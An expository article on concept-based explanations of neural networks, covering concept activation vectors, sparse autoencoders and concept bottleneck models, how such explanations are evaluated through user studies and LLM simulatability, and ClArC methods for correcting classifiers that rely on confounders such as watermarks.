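# Evaluating concept-based explanations of neural networks by what they let us do

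## What concept-based explanations are and how a task can test them

Concept-based explanations describe what a neural network computes in terms of *concepts*, which are properties that a person can name, such as "striped", "watermark" or "female", and that the network may represent internally. They are a family of methods in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Older explanation methods mostly work with pixels or single words. It is hard to tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounds right. One way to test an explanation is to use it to repair a model or steer its output, and then measure the result.

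A horse classifier shows why such repairs matter. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. It did very well on the benchmark's test photographs, including those of horses, but it had come to rely on a source tag, a small watermark found on about one fifth of the horse photographs. Without the tag, it no longer recognised the horse. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". The test set could not expose the fault because its photographs, like the training photographs, came from Flickr, where, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark.

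That classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique. The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared with it relied on the horse and rider instead. But neural networks have the same kind of fault for other classes. The same network partly recognised aeroplanes by the artificial padding at the image border. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, a widely used image network, uses Chinese-character watermarks to help predict the class "carton".

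The tag, the padding and the Chinese characters are *confounders*, cues that go with the label in the training data but are not valid reasons for it. The link between such a cue and the label is called a spurious correlation. Researchers also speak of the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated signals.

A concept-based explanation of VGG16's behaviour would be a statement like "the score for 'carton' rises when the image contains Chinese characters". A heatmap, the more common kind of explanation, colours in the pixels that contributed most to one prediction. It shows where the evidence for that prediction is, but the viewer has to work out what the evidence is and whether it has the same effect in other images. Some confounders also have no particular location, such as a colour cast that covers every pixel of one hospital's microscope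 slides and makes them pinker than another's.

There is no agreed formal definition of a concept. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, acknowledged that concepts are hard to define precisely and instead listed properties they should have: examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, look alike, and matter to the prediction. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, found that usage varies and that most work in the field treats anything natural language can describe as a concept. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept formally as a function that gives every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). This definition specifies the form of a concept but does not require that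 people can name it.

### Concept activation vectors

When a network processes an input $x$, each layer produces a vector, the layer's *activation* $a(x)$. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed representing a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors. To find the direction for "striped", an analyst collects some striped images (a few dozen from a search engine can be enough) and some random ones, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The *concept activation vector* (CAV), $v$, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

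The next question is whether the network uses the direction. Let $s_k(a)$ be the score the rest of the network gives to class $k$, say "zebra", when the layer's activation is $a$. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is the slope along the CAV, $\nabla s_k(a(x)) \cdot v$. If the gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the slope is $1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$, so a step of length 0.1 towards "striped" raises the zebra score by about 0.26. The *TCAV score* (the T is for "testing") is the share of the class's inputs for which this slope is positive:

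$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : \nabla s_k(a(x)) \cdot v > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of inputs with label $k$. If the slope is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has little influence in either direction. The formula counts signs and ignores sizes, so a concept that nudges every zebra photograph by a hair scores a perfect 1.

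Any two sets of images yield a CAV, including two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random images, and keep the concept only if a statistical test shows that the scores differ from 0.5. The vector can still change a good deal with the analyst's rather arbitrary choice of images for the second set, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors*.

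The direction that best separates two sets of activations may also differ from the direction in which the concept moves them. Suppose one neuron responds to watermarks plus overall brightness, and a second neuron responds to brightness alone. The best separator subtracts the second from the first, which gives the direction $(1, -1)$. Adding a watermark changes only the first neuron, so the concept's own direction is $(1, 0)$, 45 degrees away. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a "pattern" CAV to address this. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. If average brightness is the same in both sets, this recovers $(1, 0)$. The separator may be good enough for ranking images by how watermarked they are, but someone who wants to push activations along the vector needs the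 concept's own direction.

### From chosen concepts to discovered ones

A CAV can test only a concept that someone has already chosen. Ghorbani and colleagues tried to remove that requirement with ACE (2019), an early method for automatic concept discovery. ACE cuts the images of one class into segments at several resolutions, groups segments whose activations lie close together, discards outliers, and ranks each group by its TCAV score. For "basketball", the top-ranked group was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and nobody had to propose jerseys as a concept beforehand.

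ACE assigns each segment to a single cluster, which is a poor fit for activations that mix several concepts. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that ACE and its successors all approximate activations as combinations of directions from a learned dictionary, under different constraints. ACE's clustering is the case where each activation can use only one direction. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) allows a few directions per activation and uses a neural network to choose them.

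An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation $a$ in two steps. In the notation of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), lightly adapted:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $a$ into a vector $z$ that usually has many more entries than $a$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{a}$, a sum of a few dictionary directions (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), each weighted by its entry in $z$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few non-zero entries. Each entry of the dictionary is called a *latent*, and researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept. Latents come without names, so a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and writes a label, which is a guess and could be wrong. Intervening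 on a latent is easy. Setting latent $j$ to zero, which researchers call an ablation, subtracts $z_j$ times its direction from the rebuilt activation.

Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is missing from the explanation. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can affect the network's output. If the rest of the network changes its output by at most $L$ per unit of change in the activation, then replacing $a$ with $\hat{a}$ shifts the outputs by at most $L$ times the reconstruction error, with both measured as root mean squares. With $L = 5$ and an error of 0.1, the shift is at most 0.5. For a deep stack of layers, $L$ can be large, which makes the guarantee weak. Accurate reconstruction is also only one goal for an SAE. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, also covers how well latents match meaningful concepts, how readable they are and how well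 they keep independent concepts apart, and it warns that optimizing for one of these can worsen another.

### Concept bottleneck models

CAVs and SAEs describe a network that already exists. A *concept bottleneck model* builds the concepts in. It first predicts a fixed list of $k$ named concepts and then computes the label from those predictions alone:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{c} = h(x) \in [0,1]^k \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{y} = g(\hat{c})$$

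For a bird, $\hat{c}$ might hold the predicted probabilities of "red breast" and "hooked beak", and $g$ would predict the species from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied the design to identifying bird species and grading osteoarthritis. An expert who sees that the model got a concept wrong can overwrite that entry of $\hat{c}$ and let $g$ recompute the answer.

A concept bottleneck needs training data that labels the concepts present in each image, and somebody has to choose the list of concepts in advance. *Concept frustration* (2026) compares the two approaches on the same activation vector, using a bottleneck that maps it onto known concepts and an SAE that learns its own dictionary. The bottleneck's concepts have names from the start but may leave out something important, while the SAE may capture what they miss but its concepts start without names. Even a named concept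 may carry more information than its name suggests, since Lee and colleagues note that critics have found that concept predictions can "leak" extra information about the class label.

### The form of a downstream test

All three families produce statements that link a concept to an output, and these statements can be wrong even when they seem well supported. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, relay an example with images of bars in which the vertical bars are red and the horizontal ones green. A model can learn to rely on orientation and still get a high TCAV score for colour, because the two concepts always occur together. Recolouring the bars and checking whether the output changes would show whether the model relies on colour.

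A downstream test puts this kind of intervention to practical use. In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should judge their work by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. Their checklist includes a clear goal, a concrete action and an empirical check. A full test of a concept-based explanation has five steps.

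1. **A model with a known fault, or a target behaviour.** The fault can be natural, like the horse tag, or planted. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, put a watermark on photographs of celebrities and made it bold in 98% of the smiling faces and 2% of the others. It pays to check that the fault is really there. *SwordBench* (2026), which overlays words such as "church" on ordinary photographs, keeps only the pairs of class and word that cause a significant drop in accuracy, and one of its models, DINOv2, lost no accuracy at all.
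2. **An explanation that names a concept.** It has to be specific enough to act on: a CAV for "bold watermark", or a latent with that label.
3. **An intervention built from the explanation.** Someone removes the watermark direction from the activations, ablates the latent, or overwrites the predicted concept. Orgad and colleagues count only actions that people would not have taken without the insight.
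4. **A measurement of the intended effect and of side effects.** In *model correction* the intended effect is that the model stops relying on the confounder. In tests of *controllability* it is that a chosen change to a concept produces the intended change in the output, and no other. Damage to valid information, such as a model that forgets the watermark and also gets worse at mouths, is *collateral damage*.
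5. **A comparison with a baseline that uses no explanation.** For a language model this may be a plain instruction in the prompt. For an image classifier it may be retraining the last layer on a balanced set of photographs. If the baseline does as well for less effort, the explanation has added little to the task, however correct it may be.

Many benchmark tasks for explanations don't involve using them to repair a model or control it better. In sparse probing, for example, a simple classifier predicts an attribute of a text, such as its language, from a few SAE latents. The results are informative about the latents, and *SAEBench* describes the task as diagnostic.

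### Measuring a correction

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure for the fourth step because it can hide a classifier's reliance on a confounder, as it did with the horse classifier. Delzer and Bender instead give each image a *group label*, which combines its class with whether the confounder is present, so two classes and one confounder make four groups. The group shares below are from their more symmetric datasets, but the accuracies are invented for a classifier that relies almost entirely on the watermark.

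| Group | Share of images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not smiling, faint watermark | 49% | 98% |
| Not smiling, bold watermark | 1% | 2% |
| Smiling, faint watermark | 1% | 2% |
| Smiling, bold watermark | 49% | 98% |

Overall accuracy weights each group by its share, so it is $0.49 \times 98 + 0.01 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 2 + 0.49 \times 98 \approx 96\%$. *Average group accuracy* (AGA) is the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, $(98 + 2 + 2 + 98)/4 = 50\%$. *Worst group accuracy* (WGA) is the lowest of the four, 2%. It is useful to report both group measures because coin-flipping would also have an AGA of 50%, but its WGA would be about 50%. This classifier does far worse than chance when the watermark indicates the wrong class.

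Suppose a correction brings accuracy on every group to 90%. AGA rises from 50% to 90% and WGA from 2% to 90%, while overall accuracy falls from 96% to 90%. Anyone who chose between the two models by overall accuracy on similar data would reject the corrected one.

To compute either group measure, someone has to label the confounder in every test image, and both measures become unreliable when a group is small. The validation sets that Delzer and Bender built from these shares have 200 images, so each rare group has two, and accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Their test sets are much larger.

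An explanation is *faithful* if it agrees with what the model computes. It is *plausible* if it agrees with what a person expects or finds convincing. It is *useful* if someone who has it can do something with the model that they could not do as well without it. "It looks for a mane and four legs" would be a plausible but false account of the horse classifier. Asking people whether an explanation convinces them measures plausibility. A downstream task measures usefulness directly and faithfulness at best indirectly.

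## Why people's judgement of explanations is a weak test

Studies that test explanations by showing them to people measure different things. In some, people say whether they like the explanation or feel that they understand the model. In others, they try to predict what the model will do, a measure that researchers call *simulatability*. Still others measure whether people get better at a task, such as choosing the sounder of two models. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

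In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a widely used way of sorting such studies into three levels, summarised in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts use the explanation in real work. In *human-grounded* evaluation, laypeople do a simplified version of the task. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a computed score instead of people, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations. These levels describe who takes part and how realistic the task is, but not what the study measures. For example, researchers could have radiologists work with real scans and still record only how satisfied they were with the explanations.

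Model correction fits this scheme awkwardly. Measuring worst-group accuracy doesn't require anyone to read the explanation, so the test counts as functionally-grounded. But the outcome is a classifier that no longer relies on a watermark, which a practitioner would want anyway.

User studies are rare in machine learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These figures are rough, since a hand check of 25 answers agreed with 88% of them.

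### Whether people like an explanation

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) set out to show that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied, whatever its quality. They used puzzles to teach online workers two chess tactics, the fork and the pin. When a worker made a wrong move during practice, a program recommended the right one. One group received only the recommendation. A second also received an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third received the recommendation with a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help and filled in a questionnaire.

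The results don't support the expected effect, although the paper's abstract presents it as demonstrated. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, and the group without explanations was, if anything, slightly more satisfied. People also didn't rate the useful explanations as having more explanatory power than the empty ones.

People did score higher on the test puzzles after useful explanations than after empty ones. The score for a puzzle was $1/\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}$, so someone who needed two moves and 32 seconds scored $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. The average was 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. The questionnaire alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer a useful explanation to an empty one, or to none.

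The study has weaknesses. About 30 people per group answered the questionnaire, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. The researchers also discarded 163 of 371 test attempts because people had left them unfinished, taken too long or made too many mistakes. And they wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests what an explanation should contain more than it tests any method for producing one.

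Practitioners seem to be in a similar position to the chess players. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and about three quarters said explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Yet 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The methods may well have helped them, but their saying so is not much evidence that they did.

How convincing an explanation sounds can also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained the same scene classifier twice with the same method, using two collections of images with concept labels. With one collection, the main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink. With the other, they were plaything and road. Most people would trust the first explanation more.

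Even an explanation that sounds sensible may be doubtful. One method explained "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a network's features and found that all five concepts were harder to predict than "bathroom" itself. That makes it less likely that the network first recognises the toilet and then infers the bathroom, which is how a reader would naturally interpret the explanation. Readers can also see what they expect in an explanation. The papers that introduced ACE and TCAV cite a finding that people drew contradictory conclusions from identical explanations.

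### Whether people can predict the model

Researchers can mark people's predictions of a model's output right or wrong. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used such predictions to test whether more correct explanations produce better understanding. They showed 200 participants jagged curves. A simulated AI assigned each curve to class A or B according to whether one short stretch of 30 points contained a peak or a valley. Random bumps of similar size hid the stretch, and a heatmap showed where to look.

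The researchers controlled the heatmap's correctness by sliding the highlighted region sideways. At 70% correctness, for example, 21 of its 30 points still lay on the correct part of the curve. Each participant saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness, first on 20 practice curves with feedback, then on 20 test curves without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Afterwards, the participants described the rule they thought the AI used.

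| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean prediction accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Lowering the explanations' correctness from 85% to 70% clearly hurt people's predictions. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers found no significant drop in prediction accuracy and could rule out one as large as ten percentage points. A developer who improved a method from 55% to 70% correctness would therefore report a better score, even though users could predict the AI hardly any better than before.

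Even a perfect heatmap helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw one, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Eleven of those 23 described the wrong rule or reported no pattern. They may have learned to use the heatmap without working out what the AI was doing, or they may have found the rule hard to put into words.

People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to how accurate their predictions were. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing. The correlation between ratings and accuracy was at most 0.43 with perfect heatmaps and mostly near zero otherwise.

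Baer and colleagues tested heatmaps rather than concept explanations. They had no group without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the worst heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. Their simulated AI was also always right, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was correct about the task as well. For a model like the horse classifier, which relied on a watermark, an explanation can be correct about the model but wrong about the task. Baer and colleagues leave that case, which matters most for finding confounders, to future work.

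Ramaswamy and colleagues tested concept explanations with 125 online participants. The explanations were weighted sums of concepts. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a sofa subtracts 1.3, so a room with both gets 2.9 from those two concepts. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, watched the scores of four scene classes update, and chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

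| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of present concepts that people recognised | Accuracy at predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | not applicable | 60.0% |

Concept explanations took longer and gave little or no advantage. The standard deviations in the last column are between 22 and 30 percentage points, so a gap of five points is weak evidence of a difference.

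For the three concept groups, the last column is based on predictions that Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated from the concepts each person ticked, not on people's own guesses. They counted the class with the highest resulting score as the person's prediction. They had also chosen only photographs for which the correct concept labels led to the model's answer, so anyone who ticked exactly the labelled concepts would have scored 100%. The whole shortfall, more than a third, came from people missing concepts or ticking ones that the labels did not include. So an explanation can reproduce the model's answer on every photograph shown and still produce wrong predictions when people apply it.

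Participants also chose between explanations of different lengths, after seeing how correctness varied with the number of concepts. Most (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Many methods use far more than that, such as the concept bottleneck model for birds, which uses 112.

### Replacing the person with a language model

Studies like these are slow, and at about $800 for one experiment with 125 people, nobody is going to run hundreds of them to compare methods. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replaced the human predictor with a large language model (LLM). The models they wanted to explain were text classifiers that did jobs such as identifying someone's profession from a short biography. The test has three phases:

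1. **Introduction.** The LLM reads a description of the task. It may also see which concepts matter for each class overall, with each concept described by, for example, the five words that activate it most.
2. **Learning.** The LLM sees sample texts with the classifier's answers, and possibly the concepts that mattered for each answer.
3. **Evaluation.** The LLM predicts the classifier's answers on new texts. It gets no explanations for these, because they could give the answer away.

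If $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer and $\Psi(x)$ the LLM's prediction, simulatability is the share of evaluation texts on which they agree:

$$\text{simulatability} = \frac{|\{x \in X_{\text{eval}} : \Psi(x) = f(x)\}|}{|X_{\text{eval}}|}$$

If the LLM matches the classifier on 14 of 20 texts, the score is 0.7. The LLM has to predict the classifier's answer even when that answer is wrong. If it correctly labels a biography as a surgeon's but the classifier said "dentist", that text doesn't count as a match.

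The main gain is scale. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, which let them compare methods within identical settings and rank them by how often they beat one another. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of parts that can only be added, ranked best overall. The test also covers the whole explanation, including the words that describe each concept, whereas reconstruction error stays the same however badly the concepts are labelled.

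ConSim assumes that explanations which help an LLM would also help a person. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which helpfulness to LLMs and to people correlated, and they present their method as an approximation that can motivate human studies but not replace them. ConSim also assumes that the LLM needs the explanation to do well, which has proved doubtful.

In one condition of the follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), the LLM received only the task description and the class names, with no explanations and none of the classifier's answers. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The researchers had chosen the evaluation texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so an LLM that always gave the true label would match the classifier on 50 texts out of 100. To match it on 70, the LLM must also reproduce at least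 20 of the classifier's 50 errors. Presumably the LLM and the classifier get many of the same texts wrong.

Adding explanations made little difference. Three of the four LLMs did slightly better with them, and the fourth did worse. On a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the "dentist" concept with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another produced a concept described by "Ph.D." and "Professor" that counts against "dentist". Both methods got the same average score, 0.712. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the LLM could not solve the task on its own.

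The original ConSim experiments had included a remedy, replacing the class names with labels like "Class_1" so that the LLM has to work out what each label means. In the follow-up, the researchers tested this remedy with a deliberately useless explanation that gives the predicted class as the concept, so that the explanation for "Class_0" is "surgeon". This explanation outscored every real method, even though it reveals only what the label stands for and nothing about how the classifier reaches its answers.

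Automated simulatability can still be useful, but a high score on its own may only mean that the LLM was good at the original task or that the explanation gave away the labels. Poché and colleagues recommend using more of the classifier's errors, trying several LLMs, and always including a label-leaking baseline like theirs.

### Whether people do a task better

People usually want to decide whether to trust a classifier or to find out what is wrong with it, and few need to predict its output for its own sake. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) uses tasks based on these purposes. In one, a participant sees two classifiers give the same answer to the same text, with the words that mattered most to each highlighted, and chooses the more reasonable classifier. One is worse because the researchers stopped its training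 early or trained it on a narrower set of topics. The explanation method gains 1 point for a confident correct choice and 0.5 for an unsure one, and loses the same amounts for wrong choices.

In another of their tasks, people see only the highlighted fragments and guess which class the text belongs to. The method scores higher when their guesses match the classifier's answer. If a review classifier has learned to call anything signed "John" positive, a faithful explanation would highlight "John". In the task with two classifiers, this helps a participant spot the bad one. In the guessing task, nobody could infer "positive" from "John", so the method would score badly because its explanation was faithful. A made-up highlight on "wonderful" would score better. The two tasks can therefore rank the same explanations in opposite orders, even though both have objectively right answers.

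When people perform a task, the results also depend on other details of the experiment. In the chess study, the screen blurred for a moment whenever an explanation appeared, and Shymanski and colleagues suspect this annoyed people. A task performed by software avoids such problems, and anyone can repeat it on another model.

### The case for judging explanations by use

Orgad and colleagues think that interpretability research has lacked the pressure that benchmarks put on the rest of machine learning, where a new method has to beat the old ones at something. They call research actionable if its insights guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. They rate it on *concreteness*, which is how precisely the action is specified, and *validation*, which is how much evidence there is that the action works. "This classifier may be sensitive to watermarks" scores low on both. "Subtract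 this vector from the activations of layer 12" is concrete, and measuring worst-group accuracy before and after would help to validate it.

In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues also ask researchers to say who is supposed to act on the result, since a developer can edit activations but a doctor usually can't. They call for tests on large models and natural data, and for results that hold across models and random seeds. They object in particular to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another and not with ordinary alternatives such as prompting or fine-tuning.

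Moshkovitz and colleagues also want explanations to lead to action, but they keep people in the evaluation. They propose that researchers treat every automated metric as a hypothesis about a particular task. To test whether shorter explanations are better for debugging, for example, researchers would give groups of developers explanations of different lengths and count the bugs each group finds. If shorter explanations lead to more bugs found, researchers can use length to compare methods for debugging without repeating the study each time. Otherwise, they have no grounds for using length to measure usefulness for debugging.

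Baer and colleagues' curves show why this check is worthwhile. Heatmap overlap is a precise metric, but below 70% it gave almost no indication of how well people would predict the AI. Moshkovitz and colleagues still see validated metrics as a less expensive complement to studies with people, not a replacement for them.

David Bau objected to judging research by its use in a 2025 essay defending curiosity-driven interpretability research. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argued that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful, so it would be a mistake to demand a use from each of them now. Orgad and colleagues largely concede this, and one of their own examples supports it. A 2021 analysis by Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches keys to stored values. It recommended no particular action, but researchers later built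 on the idea to develop methods for editing a model's knowledge. A rule requiring an immediate application would have excluded this analysis. The objection is much weaker against a paper that already claims its explanations help people repair or control models, because researchers can test that claim now.

A harder objection is that some explanations are meant to inform people, so removing people from the test changes what it measures. Orgad and colleagues cite work that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to grandmasters. The only sensible test in that case is whether the grandmasters learned something. Similarly, a clinician deciding whether to override a diagnosis needs an explanation that clinicians can understand. For explanations like these, Orgad and colleagues also call for studies with human subjects, and they treat being understandable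 as separate from being faithful.

The objection also applies to concept vectors. Subtracting a vector from a network's activations has the same effect whether the vector is labelled "watermark", "direction 417" or something wrong. A successful repair therefore shows that the vector was useful, but not that anyone could have learned from its label what the network was doing. Whether it shows that the explanation was true is a separate question. Model correction tests still need human judgement for one step, which is deciding that a concept is not a valid reason for the answer. In many of these tests, the researchers planted the confounder themselves, so they had made that decision before the test began.

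## Correcting an image classifier with a concept vector

Once someone has decided that a watermark is not a valid reason to predict "horse", they can use a concept activation vector (CAV) for the watermark to stop it from affecting the network's predictions. *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC) is a family of four methods for doing this. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first two, and later papers added the others. All four use the activations of a single layer. They need some images labelled for whether the confounder is present, but nobody has to outline it, so they can also handle confounders without a location, such as a colour cast.

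### The four algorithms

P-ClArC (the P is for "projective") changes activations while the network runs and leaves its weights alone. Let $v$ be the CAV, scaled to length 1, and let $z^-$ be the mean activation of images without the confounder. The product $v \cdot a$ is an activation's reading along the CAV, or roughly how much watermark it contains. P-ClArC replaces this reading with the average reading of clean images:

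$$a' = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - z^-)\big)$$

For $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (10, 10)$, the reading is $6 + 8 = 14$. If clean images have an average reading of 4, the method subtracts $10v = (6, 8)$ from $a$ and leaves $(4, 2)$, whose reading is $2.4 + 1.6 = 4$. Setting the reading to zero would also remove the watermark, but it would move the activations of clean images away from the values the later layers were trained on.

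P-ClArC needs one set of images with the confounder and one without, but no class labels or training. It relies on the network encoding every other concept at right angles to $v$, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. If the assumption holds, clean images all have about the same reading, and the correction barely changes them.

A-ClArC ("augmentative") uses the same formula with a different reference point, the mean activation $z^+$ of images *with* the confounder:

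$$a' = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - z^+)\big)$$

If watermarked images have an average reading of 14, this turns the clean activation $(4, 2)$ back into $(10, 10)$. The network then continues training on the altered activations. Because every example now contains the watermark, the watermark no longer helps to tell the classes apart, and the network has to rely on other evidence. Anders and colleagues point out that adding a confounder can be easier to model than removing it, because an opaque watermark has destroyed the pixels underneath. A-ClArC needs training images with class labels as well as the labels for the confounder.

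Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced RR-ClArC (for "right reason"), which leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the loss during fine-tuning:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla s_k(a(x)) \cdot v\big)^2$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The product in brackets is the slope that TCAV uses. With the gradient $(3, 1)$ and the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$, the slope is 2.6 and the penalty is $2.6^2\lambda = 6.76\lambda$. If training changes the gradient to $(4, -3)$, the slope is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$ and the penalty disappears, although the score still depends on both neurons. The layers up to the chosen one must stay fixed during training, because otherwise the confounder's direction could change. RR-ClArC needs the same data as A-ClArC, plus a choice of $\lambda$.

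For a network with several classes, RR-ClArC multiplies each class score by a weight $m_k$ and penalises the slope of the weighted sum. If every weight is 1, opposite slopes can cancel and go unpenalised, such as 2 for one class and $-2$ for another. Dreyer and colleagues got better results by giving each weight a random sign for every image. To correct a single class, they can set the weights of all the other classes to zero.

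Limiting a correction to one class can be important. One experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with timestamps added to photographs of tench, a kind of fish. A-ClArC and P-ClArC made the network worse at recognising classes such as "digital clock", for which something that looks like a timestamp is valid evidence. RR-ClArC, applied only to "tench", did not make the network worse at recognising these classes.

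The fourth method applies P-ClArC only when it seems necessary. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, give the example of a network that uses hurdles to recognise horses. Hurdles are often striped, so suppressing "hurdle" could also suppress the stripes that distinguish a zebra from a horse. Their reactive version, R-ClArC, first checks a condition $r(x)$:

$$a' = \begin{cases} a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - z^-)\big) & \text{if } r(x) \text{ holds} \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

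The condition can be that the network predicts a particular class, that a separate detector finds the confounder in the image, or both. R-ClArC therefore needs the same two sets of images as P-ClArC, plus a list of affected classes, a trained detector, or both. The network runs once to check the condition. If the condition holds, the later layers run again on the corrected activation.

### Estimating the vector

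As Delzer and Bender point out, every ClArC method depends on an accurate CAV. Anders and colleagues used the weight vector of a linear classifier, also called a *filter*. Pahde and colleagues replaced it with their pattern-CAV. The difference is easiest to see when both are written as regressions over images $i$, with $t_i$ marking whether the confounder is present and with regularisation left out:

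$$\text{filter: } \min_{v,\,b} \sum_i \big(t_i - v \cdot a_i - b\big)^2 \qquad\quad \text{pattern: } \min_{v,\,b} \sum_i \big\| a_i - t_i v - b \big\|^2$$

To correct the classifier, we need to know how its activations change when the confounder appears. The pattern comes closer to describing this than the filter does, because the pattern predicts the activations from the confounder, while the filter predicts the confounder from the activations.

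The earlier example of watermarks and brightness shows what goes wrong with a filter. Let each activation be

$$a = t\,(1, 0) + e\,(1, 1)$$

where $t$ is 1 if there is a watermark and 0 otherwise, and $e$ is brightness, which averages zero and is independent of $t$. As before, the filter points along $(1, -1)$, which recovers $t$ exactly, and the pattern points along $(1, 0)$.

Now suppose P-ClArC uses the filter. The watermark's contribution is $(1, 0)$, of which $(0.5, -0.5)$ lies along the filter. The projection removes that part and leaves $(0.5, 0.5)$. The corrected activation is $(e + t/2,\; e + t/2)$, so the watermark is still there but now looks like a little extra brightness. If the class score is the sum of the two neurons, it is $2e + t$ both before and after the correction.

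Projecting out the pattern instead sets the first neuron to its clean average, zero, and leaves $(0, e)$, which is unaffected by the watermark. Brightness remains only because the second neuron also encodes it. Any valid information encoded only in the first neuron would be lost.

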